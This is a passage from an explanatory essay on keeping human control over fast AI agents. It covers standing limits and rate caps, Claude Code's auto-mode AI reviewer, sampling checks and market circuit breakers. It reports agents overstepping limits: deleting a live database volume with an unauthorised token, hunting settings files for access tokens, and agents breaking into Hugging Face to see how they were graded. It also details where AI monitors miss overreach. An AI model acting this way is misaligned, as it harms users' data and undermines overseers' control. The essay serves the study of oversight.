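
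### Where the assumptions could fail

In both theories, the mentor answers within the same step, so nothing changes while the agent waits. A real agent could take many more steps before the answer arrives, and neither theory gives it a way to determine which of them are safe. This hardly matters for decisions with a good holding action, because the agent can pause and the theorem's assumption that nothing changes is roughly right. That assumption is far from right for a share price or a spreading attack, which can change a lot during the wait.

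The mentor must also be reliable. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, so an agent can meet their standard perfectly and still repeat the mentor's errors. They suggest avoiding any high-stakes use of AI that lacks a mentor who is almost always safe. Cohen and Hutter also exclude any disaster that the mentor causes. Crane did not know what the token could do, so he would have been an unsafe mentor on the day of the PocketOS deletion, however quickly he replied.

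The assumption that answers carry over to similar cases can fail when the agent can't see how the cases differ. If people had already approved the deletion of fifty test volumes, the volume at PocketOS would have looked like another one, because the agent did not know what made it different. An agent that asks only about unfamiliar cases would have deleted it without asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent might have considered the possibility that the volume was shared, because it considers every sufficiently probable description of the world that fits the evidence. But that is also why nobody can run it on a problem of this size.

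New kinds of situation also make it harder to keep questions rare. In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the number of questions can grow with the spread of situations raised to the power n, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n is ten, doubling the spread can multiply that part of the total by 1,024. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed, whereas people change their minds about what they want, sometimes because of what the AI has done.

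### When new situations arrive faster

A pessimist can accept this mathematics and reply that a faster AI also meets new situations faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. A regulator that now faces one new kind of question a month would then face ten, or about one every three days. During the two years it takes to pass a law, technology would change as much as it now does in twenty. Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* also observes that an AI with less supervision gains a speed advantage over competitors that people supervise closely, so those who stop to ask could fall behind.

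Optimists can answer that the number of actions grows much faster than the number of kinds of action. A fleet that handles ten times as many refunds does not need ten times as many refund policies. A regulator can easily handle one question every three days, especially if AI has prepared the evidence and the options, although such preparation helps less with a law that takes two years. People also have some control over how many new situations their agents meet, since they can keep a fleet on familiar work until they have settled the next set of questions. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's avoids untried actions on its own. But staying with the familiar does not stop competitors or attackers from creating new situations, and it gives up some of the benefits of speed.

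Optimists also expect better AI to need less help. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano thought that predicting an overseer's wishes would become easier as agents became smarter. But if a fleet does ten times as much work, the share of decisions it wrongly makes without asking must fall to a tenth just to keep the number of such mistakes the same. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is strong enough for this because it limits the total risk over the whole run. However, it holds only while the mentor's answers follow one learnable pattern, and a century of change in a decade would make that much harder to count on.

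## The middle positions: limits set in advance and AI reviewers that answer for people

The pessimist and the optimist both imagine a person answering an AI's questions. Two middle positions accept that people will be too slow to answer most of those questions but hold that people will still keep control. In one, people set rules in advance and the AI acts within them. In the other, a second AI answers the questions and people check a sample of its answers.

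### Rules in place of cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for rules in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. Like the pessimists, they expect that if people had to approve every action, they would stop checking what they approved, or the system would lose business to less safe competitors. But they consider approving every action an extreme form of oversight, and conclude that people should control AI with the methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems.

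Some researchers think fast reactions matter in few areas of work. Where they do, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the reactor as a whole. People decide beforehand what the tool may do, so nobody approves each adjustment.

Some of these methods set standing limits, which are rules that restrict what a system can do from the start, without a new human decision each time. Users of Claude Code, for example, can forbid a command or require the agent to ask before running it, and Anthropic applies those rules before any AI judges the command.

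Staged release gives a new system to a few users first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a feature that lets an AI approve the agent's actions. Customers on the Team plan got it first, and Anthropic planned to extend it to larger companies within days. Anthropic later switched the feature on by default but left it off for those larger companies so that their administrators had time to review the change (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Staging helps only if the gap between stages is longer than faults take to appear. A common fault will show up within a few days, but a rare one could easily take longer.

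Other methods let people undo an action after the system has taken it. Railway waits 48 hours before destroying a deleted volume, which gives people time to restore it, but an undo doesn't need a time limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent may edit a project's files without approval because programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

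A later audit compares what a system did with what it should have done. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed. An audit can find a mistake like this and protect later patients, but it can't help the earlier ones.

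### Dangers nobody foresaw

People can write rules only about what they have thought of. Christiano wrote on Arbital that a sensible-sounding rule, such as buying anything whose price should rise by tomorrow, could lead a machine to buy an asset that it then can't sell or that is illegal to own. He expected such surprises to become more extreme as machines got a wider choice of actions.

A cap on size or rate avoids much of this problem because it works whatever causes the agent to go wrong. In the case TechRadar reported, an agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped it in under a quarter of a second and saved the other 47,900 files. Whoever set the limit would not have needed to know whether the agent might misread an instruction, obey an attacker or lose part of its memory. Stock exchanges use the same principle when they halt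 trading because prices have moved too far.

A cap also doesn't depend on the AI recognising that something is wrong, which is where the PocketOS agent failed. And people can choose the cap to suit their own latency. If they need h hours to notice a problem and stop it, and the cap lets the system lose at most r dollars an hour, then

largest loss = r × h.

A firm that can afford to lose $10,000 and might not notice a problem for 16 hours, until the next morning, should set the cap at $625 an hour. A faster machine would reach the cap sooner but could not lose more money.

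Setting a cap still takes some foresight, because somebody has to decide what to count. The PocketOS agent made a single deletion, which almost any limit on the number of deletions would have allowed. A limit on the amount of data deleted might have stopped it, but routine deletions of large test volumes would have hit the same limit. The cap must also cover the whole fleet, because a thousand agents that each stay within $625 an hour could together lose $10 million by morning.

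Some harms build up from steps too small for any cap to stop. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. AI could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the steps. In the simpler case of Wiener's bottle factory, a daily limit on output would only have postponed the owner's bankruptcy, unless the limit happened to match sales.

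### Whether companies set the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. They wanted regulation to cover what the market did not. In their main example, self-driving cars, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is some evidence against the pessimists' claim that a company that waits will lose to one that does not. The example may not apply to other AI systems, however, because car crashes happen in public and a regulator can take a car off the road.

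AI companies were less careful when testing their own agents. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented this. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release.

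They still think companies do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on alignment (giving AI the right aims). But they now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they say keeping control of more capable agents will take new research. This brings them a little closer to critical papers such as *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The Hugging Face break-in also shows why a limit must be hard to remove, since an agent that can break into another company's computers might also be able to switch off a limit stored on its own computers.

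### An AI that answers for the person

Unlike a fixed rule, an AI reviewer can judge a case nobody described beforehand. Christiano's machine that predicts a person's instructions was an early version of the idea. But the person whose answers it predicts may not understand the decision, even with hours to think about it.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for such cases. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI answer them, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round. Someone deciding whether to delete a storage volume might ask the copies which programs use it, whether it has a recent backup and who owns the data, then combine the answers without examining the whole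 system.

Training an AI this way would take far too much of a person's time. So Christiano and colleagues added a second model that learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, then produces the training examples in the person's place. This second model is a precursor of today's AI reviewers, since it supplies judgments a person would otherwise have to give. People still have to take part during training, because the AI's copies keep changing and the second model has to learn how a person would respond to their new answers.

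Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five computing puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. With amplification, the model learned almost as quickly from only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question. This suggests that a model can learn a way of judging from relatively few examples. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments are not evidence that people can split real decisions into parts that an AI can answer.

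### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is an AI reviewer in everyday use. Without it, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is the default for people using the current version in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. They can switch to a manual mode that asks about every action.

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

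1. Reading and searching go ahead without review, as do actions that the user has chosen always to allow. Very broad permissions, such as one to run any command, lapse when auto mode starts.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can review them through version control.
3. The AI reviewer judges everything else, including most commands, requests to websites, changes to files outside the project and the starting of further agents.

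The reviewer, which Anthropic built on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the action again and reasons about it before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so neither the agent nor an attacker who puts instructions on a web page can talk it into a bad decision.

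The reviewer has more than twenty standard rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping the checks on shared systems. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from the remote server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

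In another incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. The PocketOS agent also used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Because nobody had asked for a deletion, a reviewer with these rules would have had good reason to block the PocketOS deletion, even without knowing that the volume held the live database.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, without asking anyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running where it cannot ask a user, the program shuts down. This backstop is itself a limit set in advance, and it applies regardless of why the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't. But it counts only blocked actions, so if the reviewer allows a disastrous one, the user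 is never asked about it.

Anthropic ran the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also allowed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. By using the full reviewer, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

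Auto mode also lacks the random sample in Christiano's design. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

### What checking a sample can find

Random checks can turn up mistakes of that kind. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is bad and that people check 500 a day. The chance that they see at least one bad decision on the first day is

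1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 5 percent.

After 60 days they have checked 30,000 decisions, and the chance has risen to 95 percent. At two minutes a check, the checking takes just under 17 hours a day, or two full-time jobs.

| How common bad decisions are | Chance of seeing one in a day | Chance in 60 days | Days for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | almost certain | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 60 |
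| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 26% | 600 |

The number of decisions the system makes hardly affects these chances, so if the fleet grows tenfold, two people can keep sampling it and learn as much about its error rate as before. But the damage in the meantime grows. In 60 days, a fleet that makes 24,000 decisions a day will make about 144 bad ones, and one that makes a million a day will make about 6,000.

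Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the 144 bad decisions are refunds that are each wrong by $10, they cost $1,440 in total, and people can correct the system before the loss becomes serious. Sampling is most useful for mistakes like these, which might draw no complaints. If each mistake destroyed a customer's database, customers would report the problem long before sampling revealed it.

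Sampling offers almost no protection against a single disastrous decision. The chance that such a decision is among the 500 that people check that day is about 2 percent for the smaller fleet and 0.05 percent for the larger one. Even if someone checks it, the system has usually acted already.

*Low stakes alignment* expresses the difference mathematically. Let ρ be the most harm any one decision can do, and k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on what has happened. Correcting mistakes afterwards is enough if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. A cap on the size of each action can help by keeping ρ small. The remaining mistakes are then mostly small, and sampling can find those that keep happening.

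The people who check must also recognise a bad decision when they see one. If they recognise only half, they need 120 days instead of 60 to reach a 95 percent chance of finding one. If they never recognise a certain kind of mistake, they won't find it however many decisions they sample.

### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may overlook the same things as the agent it reviews, particularly if both are copies of one model. When auto mode came out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be both the agent and the reviewer. If agents make one bad decision in 1,000 and the reviewer misses 17 percent of those, about one in every 6,000 decisions is a bad one that gets through. If the reviewer always shares the agent's misunderstanding, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Anthropic's 17 percent figure comes from 52 cases and already includes the effect of any shared blind spots in them, but the overlap could be larger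 for a new kind of mistake.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer helps, because the reviewer then starts from the user's words rather than the agent's account of its actions. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse at judging agents that overstepped when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Hiding these cannot correct a false belief that both models picked up in training, but people who check a random sample may be able to, provided they do not hold the same belief. Relying on AI reviewers may also become riskier, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

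Predicted answers are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations. As a comment on Arbital points out, a person might immediately object in a critical new case where the machine predicted no objection, which is a reason to keep people in the loop.

Christiano had argued on Arbital that any failure by a machine with good predictions is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too. He also suggested a test in which people would record the circumstances of some decisions, think about them at length, and see whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot had come closer to their considered answer. If the machine had, the case for asking a person who has to hurry would be weaker. The result would be weaker evidence about a critical new situation, because the test can use only situations that have already come up.

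### Whether a predicted answer carries authority

Correctly predicting that a person would agree to an action is not the same as having their permission. Crane might have agreed to the PocketOS deletion if the agent had asked, but that does not mean he allowed it. The reviewer made this kind of mistake in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, recognizing that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluding that something the user had said authorized it. For example, one user had asked an agent to clean up a proposed change to a program, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the existing record of the work.

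Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that people give authority in advance all the time. A manager who lets a deputy sign contracts worth up to $5,000 is responsible for those contracts even without reading them. Similarly, an AI reviewer's approval could have authority because a person appointed the reviewer, decided what it may approve, checks some of its work and can dismiss it. The reviewer's accuracy would be a reason to appoint it but would not give it authority by itself.

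This is a good reply for routine decisions, but the deputy can't sell the company, even if certain that the manager would agree. Likewise, an AI reviewer has no authority over a kind of decision that nobody has handed to it, even if it could predict the answer. Voters may also care about making a decision themselves, which a correct forecast of their vote would not let them do. This concern applies to Christiano's idea that the overseer whose answers a machine predicts could be a whole democracy.

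## Financial markets: trading that outran people and the pauses added afterwards

Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether people can regain the time to judge once automation has removed it. Exchanges and their regulators have been trying to restore that time for years. Computers took over most trading long before anyone built an AI agent, and after several expensive failures the authorities began requiring them to pause.

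### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon US share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains a long summary of their report.

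The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that kept its sales at 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold them in about 20 minutes.

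The 9 percent rule created a feedback loop. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the price fell about 3 percent.

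By 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders were largely trading with one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market, halted trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The exchange's software did this without anyone there deciding to. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the software halts trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price too far at once. For the E-Mini, the limit was six index points, a little over half a percent.

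Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, then climbed, and by 3:08 it had returned to its 2:32 level. The fund company's program ran until about 2:51. It had sold 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, as the price rose.

### Who used the five seconds

Five seconds is long enough for a person who has already decided to buy to press a button, but too short to find out why the market has fallen 5 percent and judge whether it will fall further. Nobody used the pause to switch off the program that was selling, either. If the halt stopped the crash, it did so in some way other than giving people time to understand the fall or stop the program.

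During the halt, traders and their programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened as it does every morning, with an auction that set a single price from all the waiting orders. Buy orders could therefore build up before sellers traded against them. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause, and they thought such pauses give people time to reassess their strategies and programs time to reset.

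Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-Mini trade that day, but when they presented the results, they still listed how the pause had worked as an open question. They classed an account as a long-term buyer or seller if it finished the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. Their figures do show what changed, and the table converts their totals into contracts per minute.

| Period | Net purchases by long-term buyers | Net sales by long-term sellers |
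|---|---|---|
| From 2:32 to the halt | 3,700 a minute | 6,200 a minute |
| From the halt to 3:08 | 4,900 a minute | 4,900 a minute |

After the halt, buyers bought about a third more per minute, sellers sold about a fifth less, and the two sides balanced. The high-frequency traders kept much the same strategy.

These records identify accounts, so they can't show whether a person or a program placed an order. Kirilenko and colleagues report that prices stabilised in the 25 seconds after the market reopened, and date the push from long-term buyers to 2:46. That is long enough for a trader at a screen to see that the fall has stopped and decide to buy. Judging by the timing, the five-second pause most likely broke a chain reaction among machines, and people who helped the recovery did so in the minutes that followed. The price might also have turned without the pause, since it had fallen 5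 percent for no good reason.

### When each firm paused by itself

A second crash, in the shares of individual companies, began just as the E-Mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move, so that traders and risk managers could check the market before resuming. Many people want AI agents to pause for human review in a similar way.

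The people considered whether the prices came from faulty data, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many decided to stay out of the market. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Each firm had good reasons to wait, but together they removed most of the buyers. Customers' orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. For some orders, the only bids left were one-cent placeholders, which firms had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Lee, Cheng and Koh report in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* that shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. That was more than two minutes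 after the E-Mini had begun to recover.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and resumed trading.

A holding action that is safe for one firm can harm everyone relying on that firm to keep trading. CME's halt avoided this problem because it stopped the whole E-Mini market at once, so nobody had to sell while the buyers were away. Lee and colleagues suspect that pauses starting at different times in different markets made the crash worse. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, and automated orders probably went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers.

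### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges, cost it more than $460 million, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had previously switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not tested Power Peg since. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that were already complete. It produced four million trades from 212 small customer orders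 in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that something was wrong, because a huge position was building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, since that account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

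The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. A limit that blocked orders could have stopped the router in about a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

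Forty-five minutes is 540 times as long as CME's pause. Knight's staff noticed the problem almost immediately, so most of the delay came from trying to understand it, and their first answer was wrong. They could have limited the damage without understanding the problem by disconnecting the router, an obvious holding action, but Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept it to around $50 million.

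### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's trading error in London on 2 May 2022 was closer to escalation, because the software did stop to ask a person. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the case in May 2024 notices fining the bank's London trading firm a total of £61.6 million.

A Citigroup trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them, and did. The bank's automatic controls blocked more than half of the basket. The rest went to a program that began selling it across Europe, and share prices in several countries briefly fell. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

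The trader could take as long as necessary to read the warnings. Approval fatigue may have played a part, but the window would have been a poor way to ask even a rested person, because the software buried the one fact that mattered among hundreds of lines. Under the cost rule for asking, checking with a person was well worthwhile because the possible loss was enormous, but it achieved nothing because the trader did not catch the mistake.

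The blocks worked automatically, and Citigroup could have set one to refuse the whole order. After that, the slow pace of the selling program limited the loss. The program was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1 percent of what it had received when the trader intervened. The program that the fund company used in 2010 had no such limit on its pace.

### The rules that followed

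Within weeks of the 2010 crash, Schapiro (2010), then SEC chair, told a Senate committee that the exchanges had proposed five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10 percent. The pauses began in June, and the SEC later replaced them with price bands.

According to the SEC, the Dow Jones index was down 9.16 percent at 2:47 that day, which was not enough to trigger the old market-wide halt. Today's version first triggers when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent.

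| Rule | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before trading | A broker's system rejects orders that look wrong or exceed a set amount of money | Choose the limits beforehand |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and stops it from sending more | Usually decide when to use it |
| Price band for each share | Prevents trades too far from the recent average price; trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds | Can reconsider their orders during the pause |
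| Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent | Can reconsider their orders during the halt |
| Cancelled trades | Exchanges undo trades at clearly mistaken prices | Apply the exchange's rules afterwards |

None of these rules requires a person to approve an order before it goes to the market. Most are standing limits, and the halts and bands are also circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. A circuit breaker gives people time, but they have to work out for themselves what needs deciding.

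European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. A person has to trigger it, so its usefulness depends on the firm's ability to recognise an emergency. One might have saved Knight, but only if someone had been ready to use it before knowing the cause of the problem.

The SEC adopted its rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight failed. The rule already required brokers to have controls that would stop mistaken orders, and Knight's chief executive had to certify that the firm complied. Such rules protect a market only if firms build the limits into their trading systems.

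Cancelling trades gives people the most time, since they can do it after the market has closed. On 6 May 2010 exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel trades that were at least 60 percent out of line. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at very bad prices stood. Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party, because a firm that bought shares during the crash and sold them on could find that the exchange had cancelled the purchase but not the sale. Lee and colleagues worry that this discourages people from stepping in to buy next time, and some firms cited it in 2010 as a reason to stay out.

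### Whether halts help

The market-wide halt had its main test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus triggered it on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The group could not observe how those days would have gone without the halts, and its members had helped run the system they were judging.

On 24 August 2015 the pauses for single shares worked much less well. Prices fell steeply at the opening, and the SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Firms normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its basket, but they couldn't work out that value while some of the shares in it were not trading. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, and trading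 in them paused, reopened and paused again. People had five minutes during each pause but lacked the information they needed to make use of the time. The exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares.

Critics also argue that a halt can bring on the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect the market to close soon have a reason to sell at once, which economists call the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how this could arise in theory. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when its new circuit breaker closed the stock market early on two of its first four days. The second time, the trading day lasted less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the system that night. But China's thresholds for pausing trading and for closing the market were close together, at 5 and 7 percent, so investors who had waited through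 the pause could see that they might have very little time left to sell.

More systematic research gives a less alarming picture. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a share's price could move in a day. It found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit. The evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak, although the fear about halts mainly concerns selling.

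*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) uses Nasdaq data to examine trading around the pauses that the US introduced after 2010. The pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and helped the market find a better price, but they did not calm it. Prices swung more afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. This is roughly what one would expect if people use a pause to rethink what a share is worth, return with different views, and need further trading to settle on a price.

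Overall, the evidence supports trading halts that stop everyone at once, last long enough for people to make the necessary decision, and end with an orderly reopening. It is weaker for separate pauses in assets that depend on one another.

### A market without halts

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade day and night and have no common circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, after US stock markets had closed, President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent, and many smaller currencies fell much further. Over about 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, the largest such total the data firm CoinGlass had recorded.

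A trader who borrows must leave some money with the exchange as security, and if losses use up too much of it, the exchange's software automatically sells the position. The sale lowers the price, which leaves other traders short of security, and the software sells their positions too. In principle, each trader could have prevented the sale of their own position by adding more money, but many had no time and some were asleep.

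The token USDe is meant to stay close to a dollar. On the exchange Binance, it dropped to about 65 cents while trading near a dollar elsewhere, and the software sold positions that used it as collateral. A person given ten minutes could have compared the two prices and seen that Binance's was wrong. Binance later corrected some of the damage by paying customers about $283 million in compensation.

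A halt would not necessarily have prevented the losses. Crypto traders had borrowed far more heavily than most owners of shares, and a halt can trap someone who urgently wants to get out of a position. One exchange could not have done much by halting alone, because trading would have moved to the others, as it probably did between stock exchanges in 2010. Regulators can give people time to react by halting every stock exchange at once, but no one has that power over crypto.

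### AI agents in the market

Central bankers are now asking what happens if AI agents do the trading. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, accepted much of the pessimists' argument about speed in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference. She doubted that people could realistically approve everything an agent does, whether it trades or shops and pays on someone's behalf (Breeden, 2026).

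Breeden's main worry about trading was herding. If many agents react to an event in the same way, they could all sell together and turn a bad day into a crash. Lee and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier simulation of simpler trading programs. Once programs that follow price trends made up somewhere between 60 and 80 percent of the participants, orders gathered on one side of the market and prices became erratic. The Bank has been running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

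One remedy Breeden wanted to explore was a limit, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. As with the pauses exchanges adopted after 2010, people would decide in advance when the machines must stop. But herding could weaken such a halt. In 2010 the market recovered partly because some investors thought the price was wrong and bought. If investors spend a 15-minute halt asking the same few AI models what to do, they may return with much the same orders they had before.

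Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about AI trading systems since at least 2024. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported him saying that year that heads of trading would answer for anything that went wrong, even though traders might not fully understand the AI. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His tone was more urgent by November 2026, when he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make price swings larger and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month raised similar concerns about volatility and liquidity (Business Quarter, 2026,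 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

These warnings are about what agents could do, and no crash has yet shown whether they are right. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly. Traders interviewed the same November for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships would keep people in the job for a while. The traders have an interest in saying so, but their employers also have reason to be careful, because a firm that gives an agent control of its money takes the first losses.

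## Cyber defence: attackers who do not wait for an answer

Nobody can pause an attacker the way a regulator can halt every stock exchange at once to give people time to think. The attack continues while a defender's software waits for a person to decide what to do. Defenders faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and it has led them to automate many, but not all, of their decisions.

### The Slammer worm

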